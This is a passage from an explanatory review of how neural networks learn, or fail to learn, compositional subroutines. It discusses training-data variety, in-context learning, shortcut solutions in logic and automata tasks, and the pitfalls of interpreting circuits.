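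The programs that Wu and colleagues used avoid this problem because they contain all the assignments. An attention head in any layer can retrieve "b = 8" from an earlier position, so the network does not have to store the fact in its weights. The adder that Exoo and colleagues found depends on the weights of one layer, but numbers and variables both reach that layer in time. Using the result of one sum in another would be harder because the second addition would need the adder after the network had already run that layer, just as the second fact lookup needs the lower layers.

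### Symbols with no fixed meaning

In all these tasks, at least some symbols mean the same thing throughout training. The number 17 is always 17, for example. Todd and colleagues removed these fixed meanings in their algebra task. Their four-layer transformer reads up to 200 equations about group elements, such as "ab = c", written with 16 symbols. It has to work out from these equations how the symbols are related.

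One attention head in the last layer does several jobs. If the question is "ab =" and "ab = c" has already appeared, the head copies the answer from the earlier equation. Inserting this head's output from such a sequence into one without the earlier equation raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also copies the answer from "ba = c", with a smaller effect of 0.48.

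Copying from the reversed equation is a shortcut that can give the wrong answer, because *ab* and *ba* are different in some groups. The head usually copies the symbol it attends to even when that symbol is wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct the error.

The copying head also helps with identity elements. If *e* is the identity, then *ea* is *a*. Another head raises the scores of both symbols in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of *e*, which leaves *a* as the answer. So the copying head serves several tasks but doesn't always perform the same step, since it raises a symbol's score in some problems and lowers it in others.

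The network seems to recognize identity elements in a content-independent way. The vectors for problems with an identity element differed from the others along one main direction, regardless of the symbol or group. When the researchers took a problem without an identity element and moved its vector along this direction, the network raised the scores of both symbols in the question, as it would for an identity.

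The network was much less accurate when it had to combine equations in a chain. Suppose it is given *cd = b*, *ac = e* and *ed = f*, and has to find *ab*. In a group, *a*(*cd*) = (*ac*)*d*, so *ab = ed = f*. The network got 60 per cent of problems of this kind right when given 50 equations. It got at least 97 per cent right on problems it could solve by copying, recognizing the identity or ruling out other answers. Accuracy on the chained problems was also the last to improve during training.

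### From formal tasks to language

Language contains versions of all these operations. A reader has to find what "the company" or "she" refers to among several possibilities, as the network finds the value of a variable among distractors. Two contracts may define "the Supplier" as different companies. Phrases such as "the birthplace of the author's wife" require a chain of lookups.

However, a variable in these programs has one name, and the network only has to match it exactly. In English, "Michelle", "she" and "Barack's wife" can refer to the same person, and "she" can refer to different people within one paragraph. Grammar and meaning both help determine which person is meant. A network could have a perfect procedure for looking up variables and still fail to recognize which words count as the same variable.

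The formal tasks also have small, closed vocabularies. Even Todd and colleagues used symbols that appeared many times in training, although the symbols' meanings changed. These experiments therefore test new combinations, positions or meanings, but not new symbols.

The training data also differs. Wu and colleagues had to adjust their programs to make shortcuts less useful, and their network still kept one. Ordinary text has no such adjustment, but it often presents the same fact in several forms, such as "Michelle was born in 1964" and "Barack married Michelle, who was born in 1964". If a fact has to appear in the right position before a network can use it in a second step, this variety could make reuse easier to learn from language than from a list of isolated facts.

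## How the training data decide which solution is learned

The same network design can learn a general procedure or a shortcut, depending on its training data. To find out which properties matter, researchers keep the design fixed and change one property at a time, such as the number of different words, how often each word occurs, or whether the answers include intermediate steps.

### More verbs in the same number of commands

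Lake and Baroni's networks could not interpret "jump twice" after training on data in which "jump" appeared only by itself. But the networks had only three other verbs to learn from in the dataset, SCAN, and learning how each of three verbs behaves may be as easy as learning how verbs behave in general.

In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added verbs such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same rules as "walk", to the training set. They dropped some of the original commands to keep the training set from growing. "Jump" still appeared only once, by itself, and the test stayed the same.

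Both transformers and LSTMs became more accurate on "jump" commands as the number of verbs rose, eventually getting nearly all of them right. With many verbs, a transformer did well after about 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number. The researchers also tried combining 100 verbs in full use with ten verbs that each appeared only once, by itself. The best transformer got 94.5 per cent of the commands with those ten verbs right. So the original failure on "jump" does not show that these networks are unable to learn how verbs behave in general.

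The extra verbs helped only if they appeared in enough commands. In one version of the data, a tenth of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, while most of the others appeared in just one. Networks trained on this version did poorly, but those trained on versions where the verbs' frequencies differed less did well.

The number of words may also explain why transformers do better on the lexical cases in *COGS* than on "jump". *COGS* has 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 names that show how words of their kind can be used. When Patel and colleagues removed some of these words but kept the size of the training set fixed, accuracy fell.

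In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) measured the effect on three-layer transformers by adding examples with new words to three datasets while keeping the number of training steps the same. One SCAN test is the "jump" test, and another withholds "around right". GeoQuery consists of questions people wrote in ordinary English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

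| Training data | "Jump" | "Around right" | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 19.9 | 42.4 |
| Enlarged 2 times | 77.4 | 73.0 | 45.9 |
| Enlarged 20 times | 99.7 | 99.4 | 47.9 |
| Enlarged 200 times | 99.9 | 99.0 | 45.7 |

Larger sets contain both more words and more examples. To separate the two, the researchers cut the set enlarged 20-fold to the size of the set enlarged twofold, but kept its wider vocabulary. Accuracy on "around right" was 96 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary twofold set, so most of the gain came from variety. On GeoQuery, the same change lowered accuracy slightly, from 46 to 44 per cent. A wider vocabulary leaves fewer examples of each word, which seems to do more harm in ordinary English than in SCAN.

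Zhou and colleagues argue that variety helps because each new example adds to what a network has to memorize, while a correct rule stays the same size. One of their experiments supports this explanation particularly well because the added data contained no new information. They copied the whole vocabulary up to 200 times under new names and rewrote the examples with the copies. Accuracy on "around right" rose from 20 to 96 per cent.

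Repetition had the opposite effect. In one GeoQuery experiment, the networks saw only a fifth of the examples at first, and the researchers gradually added the rest. Accuracy dropped from 42 to 25 per cent. When the first examples also covered only a fifth of the basic words, accuracy dropped to 2 per cent, even though the networks eventually trained on the full dataset. Early memorization can apparently prevent a network from learning a general rule later.

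Simpler examples can also help, depending on the test. In an expanded version of SCAN, limiting training commands to 62 words instead of 500 raised accuracy on "jump" from 17 to 47 per cent. A short command makes it easier to see what each word contributes. But when test commands were up to twice as long as those in training, accuracy rose from about 15 per cent with training commands of up to 62 words to over 80 per cent with training commands of up to 250.

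### Keeping a procedure while replacing the words

If a network learns a general procedure from varied data, the procedure might still work after further training on a less varied language. Patel and colleagues tested this by training a transformer first on commands with 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data.

The network did very badly on "jump" commands when all its weights could change, but it was nearly perfect when the researchers froze everything except the word embeddings and the output layer. The frozen layers could evidently process a verb that was new to them, as long as it had suitable input and output vectors. But training on three verbs damaged this ability when those layers weren't frozen.

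This is good evidence that the middle of the network did not need to learn "jump" separately, but weaker evidence that one rule covers all verbs. A network with 50 separate verb rules could also pass if "jump" received an embedding close to that of an old verb such as "swim", and the output layer then produced JUMP where it used to produce SWIM. To rule this out, a researcher could check whether "jump" had replaced one particular verb in this way.

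### Writing out the intermediate results

The format of the answers matters as well. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to apply five functions in a row to a string of six symbols. Each function replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed table. Each of the five steps either applies one of four functions or leaves the string unchanged, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations.

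In the *step-by-step* format, the network writes the string after each function, and training on about 100 combinations was enough for it to handle all 3,125 almost perfectly. In the *direct* format, it writes only the final string, and it failed to generalize even after training on 2,000 combinations.

Even with step-by-step answers, LSTMs failed in the same experiment. So did transformers trained only on single functions, which had learned every function but had never seen two of them combined.

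The step-by-step format makes it easy to reuse a subroutine because the network reads each intermediate string as new input, so it can use the same weights for all five functions. A one-layer transformer also generalized. It attended to the name of the next function and the symbol to be changed. The correct answer became readable only after the feed-forward layer, which suggests that this layer applies the function. The researchers did not ablate or patch these parts, so this account is less certain than those for the variable lookup and addition networks.

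The procedure depended partly on position. In the basic training data, each function had a fixed place in the command, such as third. The networks failed on test commands with functions in other places unless training had included examples of such commands. With 100 of these examples, they succeeded on some of the roughly four million possible commands, but did worse the more functions had moved.

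Ramesh and colleagues suggest that direct answers are harder for the same reason as the two-step facts that Wang and colleagues studied. The network has to apply all the functions in one pass through its layers, so it needs more than one copy of any function that can come early or late in the order.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the direct test with 3,125 combinations each function always had the same place. Each place could have had its own layers, and no function would have needed a copy. Ramesh and colleagues also prove that a transformer with a suitable solution exists. The failure therefore seems to come more from which solution training finds than from what the design can represent.

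Direct answers did work when one function replaced symbols and the other rearranged their positions. After training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs, the network generalized to all of them. The researchers suspect this is because the two functions change different properties of the string. The functions also give the same result whichever one the network computes first.

### Using the context or using memory

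A network can often predict a word either from earlier in the text or from what it memorized during training. Only the first method, which induction heads use, works for new associations.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the statistical properties of language that lead a network to use its context rather than memorized answers. Instead of words, they used pictures of handwritten characters with numbered labels. Each sequence contained eight pictures, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorize the label or copy it from an earlier example in the same sequence.

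To test for copying, the researchers used characters that were absent from training and labeled them 0 or 1 at random, so the network could not rely on memorized labels. It succeeded only when the training data had two properties. The data had to be *bursty*, meaning that a character that appears once in a sequence tends to appear there again, as a person's name does in a news story. They also had to contain many different characters, each fairly rare. Giving the same character different labels in different sequences helped further, much as Lake and Baroni's changing word meanings did.

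The same properties made the networks worse at remembering labels. Language models need both abilities, and a third property of language made both possible. In most languages, a few words are very common and most are rare. This roughly follows *Zipf's law*:

frequency of the word ranked *r* ∝ 1 / *r*^α

In natural languages, α is close to 1, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. When α was 0 and all characters were equally common, the networks used the context but memorized nothing. When α was well above 1, they memorized the common characters and lost the ability to use the context. When α was about 1, they memorized the common characters and used the context for new ones.

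The design mattered too. LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks with the same number of weights never did better than chance at using the context.

Later experiments showed that this ability may not last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks for up to 100 times as long. The networks learned to use the context and then gradually stopped, although using it would always have given the right answer. Their error on the training data kept falling throughout. The same happened when the researchers replaced the pictures with word vectors from a language model.

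In grokking, a general solution replaces a narrow one, but the reverse happened here, so longer training does not always favour the more general procedure. Having more characters, or frequencies with an α of 1, delayed the loss of the general solution but did not prevent it. Penalizing large weights seemed to prevent it.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) shows what replaces in-context learning when a two-layer transformer loses it. Suppose that in training, character X always has label 24 and Y always has label 25. The researchers showed the network X with 25 and Y with 24, then asked for the label of X. Early in training, the network followed the context and answered 25, but later it answered 24, the label X always had in training.

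In the later strategy, the network had memorized which label belongs to X, but it used that knowledge only to choose among the labels in the sequence. When the right label was missing from the sequence, the network did barely better than chance.

Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and copy it to the output. The first layer changes during training. At first, its heads link each picture to the label that follows, as previous-token heads do. Later, they attend to their own position, so this link disappears. When the researchers replaced the second layer of networks from different points in training with the one from the end of training, the networks' behaviour hardly changed, except for networks from the very beginning.

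The copying step is thus a subroutine shared by two strategies, one that works for new pairings and one that depends on memorized pairings. A researcher who found only the copying heads could not tell which strategy the network was using. The training data can also determine which strategy the network keeps. When the picture to be labelled was identical to one in the context, rather than a different drawing of the same character, the network kept using the context.

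*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of this change, based on a simplified model that switches between predicting from memory and predicting from the context. The theory identifies properties of the data under which the use of context appears and later fades. Transformers trained on the same simplified data behaved similarly.

### The order in which skills develop

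Even when a task has an obvious sequence of steps, a network may not learn them in that order. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million weights to add four numbers below 1,000, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The numbers were written digit by digit.

People add from right to left because each column may carry into the next. The networks learned the digits of the answer from left to right, with the thousands first and the units last, even when they had to write the answer backwards, which should have favoured adding from right to left. When they multiplied a long number by a single digit, they learned the outer digits of the answer first and the middle digits last.

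The researchers attribute this to which clues are easiest to find in the data. If one of the four numbers is large, the thousands digit of the answer tends to be larger, so a network can improve its guesses of that digit by looking at a single input digit. A single input digit doesn't help predict the last digit of the answer. If one number ends in 9, the answer is still equally likely to end in any digit, because the other three numbers can end in anything.

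Information about the carry gives the network a clue to the answer's last digit. If the units column carries nothing, its four digits add up to less than 10, so if one of them is 9, the other three are 0 and the answer ends in 9. A network has to estimate the carries to get the higher digits exactly right, and those estimates could then help it with the lower digits.

An experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the networks failed to learn the lower digits after hundreds of thousands of steps. The random digits might have disrupted training, so in a second test the researchers kept the answers correct but did not train the networks to predict the thousands digit. Accuracy on the three lower digits again stayed at chance.

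A network could learn the thousands digit first and still end up with a correct method for carrying, so an unusual order of learning does not prove that the final procedure is wrong. The sorting results are more worrying because they show errors that remain after training.

Sorting two numbers of equal length requires comparing only the first digit that differs. The networks learned to use all the digits at about the same time. They then sometimes mixed the numbers up, for example by turning 2741 and 2768 into 2748 and 2761. Such errors were more common when a later digit conflicted with the deciding one, as in 6589 and 6682, where the second number has the larger hundreds digit but the smaller units digit. The error rate was 6.6 per cent in cases like this and 3.6 per cent when the two digits agreed. A network that had learned to stop at the first difference would not be affected by the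 units digit.

Larger networks, with up to 100 million weights, learned addition in the same order, as did a pretrained model with a billion weights. Writing out the sums for each column changed the order, but not to the usual one.

Zhao and colleagues let the network determine the order. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, instead arranged the examples within each training sequence so that the parts of a task came before the whole. The whole task was to compute

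*b* to the power (*a* to the power *x*), modulo 59

where "modulo 59" means the remainder after division by 59. The network was not told *a* and *b* and had to infer them from examples. In a typical *curriculum* sequence, it first read ten examples of the powers of *a*, then ten of the powers of *b*, and finally four of the whole task. In the comparison condition, each sequence contained only one kind of example. Both groups of networks saw the same examples overall, but only the curriculum group saw the parts and the whole together.

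Both groups learned the task well. On pairs of *a* and *b* that were absent from training, the curriculum networks made fewer errors than the other networks, and they could usually answer the first question about the whole task before reading any example of it. Linear classifiers also recovered the intermediate value much better from the middle layers of the curriculum networks than from those of the other networks.

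The researchers then gave the curriculum networks examples of the parts that did not match the whole task. Networks trained with four or eight examples of the whole task failed and did not improve as they read more of those examples, so they must have been relying on the parts. Networks trained with sixteen improved slightly, so they seem to have both combined the parts and inferred the whole task directly.

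The networks did not simply reuse the answer to the first part, as a smaller version of the task, modulo 7, shows. If *a* is 3, *b* is 5 and *x* is 2, the first part gives 9, which is 2 modulo 7. Using 2 as the exponent gives 5 to the power 2, which is 4 modulo 7, but the right answer is 5 to the power 9, which is 6 modulo 7. For the exponent, the network needs the remainder after division by 6, not 7. It can learn *a* from the examples of the first part, but it must then use *a* to compute a different value. The experiment therefore shows that a network can carry information from one task to another, but not that it runs the same subroutine in both.

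### Why a new symbol is easier to recognize than to write

Training on varied data helps a network handle words it has rarely seen, but whether it can help with a symbol the network has never seen depends on how the network must use that symbol.

In a *template task*, the answer depends on the pattern of symbols, not on which symbols they are. The infants in Marcus's example solved one with new syllables. To do this, a network only has to detect whether two symbols are the same. Copying is also a template task, but its answer is one of the symbols.

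Suppose that every symbol has a random vector of length 1 with many entries, so that the vectors of different symbols are almost perpendicular. If an attention head adds the vectors of two symbols, the sum has length 2 when the symbols are the same and about 1.4 when they are different. This is also true of new symbols, so a later layer that has learned to respond to the longer sum could detect a repetition of a symbol it has never processed.

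Copying requires a different output for every symbol. A network that learned to copy by training only on the symbols (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) can fail on the new symbol (0, 0, 1). The third number was always zero in training, so the weights that carry it never changed, as in Marcus's copying network. If those weights started at zero, the network outputs (0, 0, 0) for the new symbol.

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* proposes a change to attention. With this change and a *b* of 0.5, the new symbol becomes (0, 0, 0.5), which still points in the right direction. The network can then write the symbol if its output vectors resemble its input vectors.

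The example also suggests why variety in the training data helps with copying. Once the training symbols point in all three directions, every weight gets some training, and a new vector is a mixture of vectors seen in training. Longer vectors require more symbols to cover every direction, which fits the paper's finding that copying fails when embeddings are large.

In two of the experiments on training data, transformers handled new inputs when the outputs were familiar. The transformers that Chan and colleagues trained could match characters they had never seen, but the labels they had to write, 0 and 1, were familiar. New characters were also easier to process than new words would be, since the network computes a vector from the picture. Patel and colleagues changed SCAN so that "jump" meant WALK. A transformer then got nearly all "jump" commands right without any extra verbs, although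 "jump" still appeared only by itself in training. Much of the difficulty with "jump" therefore lies in writing JUMP in new places, as Lake and Baroni had suspected when they compared it with "turn left".

### How far substitution can go

Some generalization requires no general procedure at all. Suppose the training data include three statements:

- Barack's wife was born in 1964.
- Malia's mother was born in 1964.
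- Malia's mother was born in Chicago.

A network might learn to treat "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" as interchangeable because they lead to the same answer. It could then infer that Barack's wife was born in Chicago without representing the person both phrases describe. Many people were born in 1964, so one shared answer is weak evidence, but a network could rely on several.

Now suppose that "the author of *Becoming*" describes the same person but appears in training only in a statement about where she studied, and that the other two phrases never appear in such a statement. The data then give no evidence that it can replace them, so a network that relies on substitution could not answer the question. A network that looks up the person first and then her place of birth still could, if it has the necessary facts.

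Researchers have called this limit the *coverage principle*. Pattern matching can reach only those new combinations that the training data connect to familiar ones through interchangeable parts. If swapping such parts can't produce the test items, a network that scores high on them must have learned something more. Otherwise, pattern matching could explain the score.

The near-perfect scores on "jump" after training with many verbs are impressive by this standard. No other word in SCAN produces JUMP, so the network could not have replaced "jump" with a word that gives the same output. It must have learned something about how verbs behave, even though their outputs differ. Substitution also cannot handle the isolated facts in the study by Wang and colleagues, so the networks that combined those facts by using the same layers twice must also have learned more than substitution.

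However, coverage does not guarantee success. The experiment with direct answers used only ten symbols, so many different beginnings led to the same intermediate symbol. The transformers were trained on 2,000 of the 3,125 combinations, which should have let substitution reach most of the rest, but they failed.

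## Telling a subroutine from a surface regularity

Pattern matching cannot solve some test items, as the coverage principle shows, but it can solve most. For those items, a researcher has to work out the answer each possible solution would produce and look for inputs on which the answers differ. The "swap" task is small enough to do this completely.

### A swap rule over twenty words

Suppose the language has 20 words, which gives 400 possible commands, including ones that repeat a word, such as "swap red red". The training set contains 300 of them. The 100 withheld commands include all 20 that have "blue" in first place. The other 80 are a random sample, and every word in them appears in the same place in at least one training command.

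A lookup table with 300 stored answers has none for a withheld command. A network that works this way would probably give the answer to a similar command instead. Given "swap red pink", it might use its entry for "swap red green" and write "green red". Only the second word is right, so the answer is wrong, and its answers to the other 99 withheld commands would be wrong too.

A network that uses a separate rule for each word in each place needs 40 rules. The rule for "pink" in second place puts "pink" at the start of the answer, whatever the other word is. Training covers every rule except the one for "blue" in first place. This network therefore gets the random 80 right and the other 20 wrong, while a general procedure gets all 100 right.

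Here, a score of 80 per cent would mean complete failure on the only word that tests for a general rule. The two groups need separate scores because that result could easily be mistaken for a general rule with a few errors. The table adds a test with a new word, "zork".

| Command | What is new | Lookup table | Word-by-word rules | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swap red pink | the pair | one word right | pink red | pink red |
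| swap blue red | "blue" in first place | "red", then a wrong word | "red", then a wrong word | red blue |
| swap zork red | the word "zork" | "red", then a wrong word | "red", then a wrong word | red zork |

No single row separates all three solutions. Only the lookup table fails on the new pair. The word-by-word rules fail on the other two commands, but a lookup table that falls back on similar commands makes the same errors there.

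A network may fail on "zork" only because the word's vectors are untrained. One remedy is to add a command "say", which repeats a word, and train the network on "say zork", so that it practices reading and writing "zork" but not swapping it. "Blue" has trained vectors but never comes second in a training answer, so a network could learn a general procedure and also a bias against writing "blue" there. Activation patching could show whether information about "blue" reaches the position where the network writes the second word.

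### Logic problems and the number of rules

With real tasks, nobody can list all the candidate solutions in advance. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies logic problems in simple English. Each problem gives some facts ("Alice is tender"), some rules ("If tender, then homely") and a statement that may or may not be provable from them. The vocabulary is 150 adjectives whose ordinary meanings don't affect the answer, and a proof takes up to six steps.

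The model was BERT, a larger version of BERT-Small. The researchers first set its weights by hand so that each layer applied the rules once to the facts known so far. This version solved every problem, so a failure after training would not mean that the network was too small.

They then generated problems in two ways. In the first, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out which statements followed. In the second, they decided which statements were true and then picked facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the language, so a network that had learned to apply the rules should do equally well on both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of proof steps.

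| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Truth first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Truth first | Truth first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Truth first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds of problem did not solve this. The network scored 95.6 per cent on six-step problems of those kinds, but only 55.2 per cent when the researchers slightly changed the second method to allow more alternative proofs.

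One surface regularity the network used is the number of rules. Adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more true statements. In the rules-first data, about half the statements were true in problems with 38 rules, compared with 93 per cent in problems with 80. To test whether the network relied on this, the researchers built a balanced version of the data in which the number of rules (up to 80) gave no clue to the answer. On six-step problems, the accuracy of the network trained on the original data fell from 95.5 per cent to 88.3 per cent when it was tested on the balanced version. A network trained on the balanced data got 94.4 per cent of those balanced problems right. It also got 68.1 per cent of the truth-first problems right, compared with 57.3 per cent for the original network.

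Rule counting therefore explains only part of the failure. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other statistical features and conclude that the network had not learned to reason. Their conclusion is convincing for the full procedure. But the rules-first network stayed above 99 per cent on truth-first problems of up to two steps and then got steadily worse, as a network might if it had learned to reason for a few steps and guessed beyond them. The paper also describes BERT as pretrained, so the result may not carry over exactly to networks trained from scratch.

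### Counting instead of keeping track

A different kind of shortcut appears in tasks that a simple machine can solve one step at a time. To decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s, a machine needs only two states and switches between them at every 1. A recurrent network can work the same way, but a transformer with a few layers can't take 100 steps in sequence.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a network doesn't need a separate layer for each step of an automaton. It can first work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring symbols, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. For 100 symbols, seven rounds are enough, because 2⁷ is 128. Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut, even if it is exactly right for every input. Here, such a solution counts as a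 shortcut only if it also relies on a surface regularity.

They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such machines, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs scored above 99 per cent. No network could have done this by storing whole sequences, because each network was trained on at most a million sequences and there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits.

For the odd-or-even task, the researchers suspected that the transformers counted the 1s and then used a memorized list of which counts are odd. When each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, only about one sequence in a thousand has a count above 65, so training provides almost no examples of high counts. A network that relies on such a list should fail on counts that were rare in training.

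The transformers' accuracy dropped as the proportion of 1s in the test sequences moved away from one half. Sorting the sequences by their number of 1s confirmed that the transformers had trouble with less familiar counts. They also did badly on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM made no errors on any of these tests, and neither did a transformer trained to write down each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent positions.

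If this account is right, the failed transformers did have a general step, counting, which works for any order of the digits, and only their last step depended on familiar cases. A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training set would not have revealed this weakness, even though almost all of its sequences were new.

### Descriptions that fit only familiar data

Looking inside a network can mislead researchers in a similar way, because they usually simplify what they find. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified descriptions as if they were networks. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, with nesting up to ten deep. The networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75 per cent accurate on nesting deeper than in training.

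The first layer of these networks computes how deeply each bracket is nested. The second uses this depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers simplified the second layer by projecting the vectors it compares onto the four directions in which they varied most. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the two often disagreed, although the original was still almost perfect. A researcher who relied on the simplified network would have concluded that the original had not learned a general procedure.

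The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but lost the finer distinctions that the network needs for harder cases. Those distinctions account for little of the variation in familiar data, so a method that keeps the largest variation discards them first.

Another simplification had the opposite effect. The second layer puts almost all its attention on one bracket, so the researchers made it put all its attention there. The simplified version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it would have made the network's solution look more general than it was.

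Friedman and colleagues also simplified single attention heads in networks trained to predict Java code. Simplifying a head that behaved like an induction head had the largest effect, on predictions of words that had already appeared in the same program. With that head simplified, the network's predictions of these words matched the original network's 75 per cent of the time in Java, but as little as 61 per cent in programming languages it had not been trained on. Copying is the most content-independent step in these networks, and it generalizes further in the original network than in the simplified version. Researchers therefore need to test a description of a circuit on withheld items, as well as the network itself.

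### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one description of a network may predict all of its answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

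They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations consistent with their activity, an average of about 536 each. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

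XOR is an extreme case because its two binary inputs have only four combinations, which put few constraints on an explanation. But the problem also occurred in a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks of a language model that each got perfect scores at identifying which person in a sentence receives something, although they shared only 4.1 per cent of their combined components.

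Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit a network equally well. An explanation can be useful if it lets us predict and control what the network does, even if others work just as well. For the "swap" network, finding two circuits in different places would not be a problem if both found the second word by its position. It would be a problem if one explanation were a general procedure, the other were a set of word-by-word rules, and both fit the 300 training commands. More tests on those commands can't distinguish the two explanations, so the network has to be tested on a new command such as "swap blue red".

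Comparing circuits also has problems. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained eight-layer transformers with about 416 million weights to write proof steps in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Four tasks needed a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Five needed a combination of rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". The names of the propositions changed at random, and the problems contained irrelevant premises.

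The researchers compared the circuits in an ordinary network with those in one that had 75 per cent of its weights set to zero. They listed the ten most important attention heads in each, and about eight heads appeared on both lists, an overlap of 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties by the heads' order in the network. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03. Comparing groups of connections gave 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. There was therefore little evidence that the two networks shared a circuit.

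Sheng and Fu also identified the components that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof but not to the circuits for its separate rules. When they removed these from the sparse network, accuracy on the five combined tasks dropped from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, while accuracy on the matching single-rule tasks stayed above 99 per cent. The extra components might pass the result of one rule to the next, as a compositional solution requires, but removing them would have the same effect if they instead stored a template for each kind of combined proof.

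The networks probably did not learn a general proof procedure. Those trained on the narrowest data scored 95.8 per cent on problems like the ones in training, but 0.5 per cent when the distracting premises changed and 0.4 per cent on deeper combinations. The circuits can still explain how the networks solve familiar problems, but they do not implement a general method of proof.

### What a convincing claim needs

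The first requirement is a simple statistical baseline. If word-by-word rules would score 80 per cent on a test, a network's 80 per cent is no evidence of anything more general. Baselines can be strong. In the logic problems, 91 per cent of the statements were true when a problem had exactly 15 facts, and 99 per cent were true when it also had 58 rules and a certain average rule length. Beating a baseline rules out only the regularities built into it, and Zhang and colleagues argue that there are far too many regularities to list. Removing just three from their data (the number of facts, the number of rules and the average rule length) would have meant generating at least 55 times as many problems.

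Researchers should predict which wrong answer an intervention will produce. Almost any damage lowers accuracy, so a drop shows only that the network needed the damaged part for something. It is more informative if an activation patch changes the network's answer from "blue red" to "green red" as predicted, because there are 399 possible wrong answers. If such predictions succeed repeatedly, general damage is not a plausible explanation.

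Such interventions are still disputed. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that replacing activity along selected directions can switch on a pathway that the network does not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that rejecting explanations on this ground would also rule out intuitive and desirable ones, and they attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Predicting errors on ordinary inputs avoids this dispute because it leaves the network unaltered. The failures on rare counts of 1s are evidence of this kind.

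The same step must also work on other content. Repeating the patch with "blue" in a place where it never occurred excludes a separate rule for each word. Repeating it on a second command, such as "last", excludes a separate copy of the step for each task. Training a network on more tasks can also narrow down the explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of valid interpretations fell as the number of gates rose to four.

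Controls such as networks with random weights and unrelated circuits test whether the method would have found a "subroutine" anyway. Sheng and Fu kept only the circuits for the separate rules in a combined proof, which preserved 92 per cent of the sparse network's predictions. Circuits for other rules preserved 72 per cent, and random components of the same number and type preserved 33 per cent. Circuits for the wrong rules thus produced about two thirds of the advantage over random components, perhaps because all the tasks share a format. A comparison with random components alone would have overstated the evidence for circuits specific to each rule.

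The 92 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the damage from removing the extra components, since this control removes them too. The control's figure is an average over three training runs and the removal experiment's comes from one, so the two may not be directly comparable.

Repeating the whole experiment with new starting weights rules out a lucky run. A best-of-20 score, like the one for the step-by-step machines, shows that training can find a solution but not that it usually does. Extracting a circuit again from the same network is a much weaker check. When Sheng and Fu did this, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size in the sparse network.

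### A sharp line or a matter of degree

Marcus treats the distinction as sharp and does not count any lookup table as an operation over variables. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view of logic. They argue that a network that judges whether a film review is positive should learn that "happy" suggests it is. But they say the rules of logic never depend on statistical patterns, so a network that relies on such patterns is not applying those rules.

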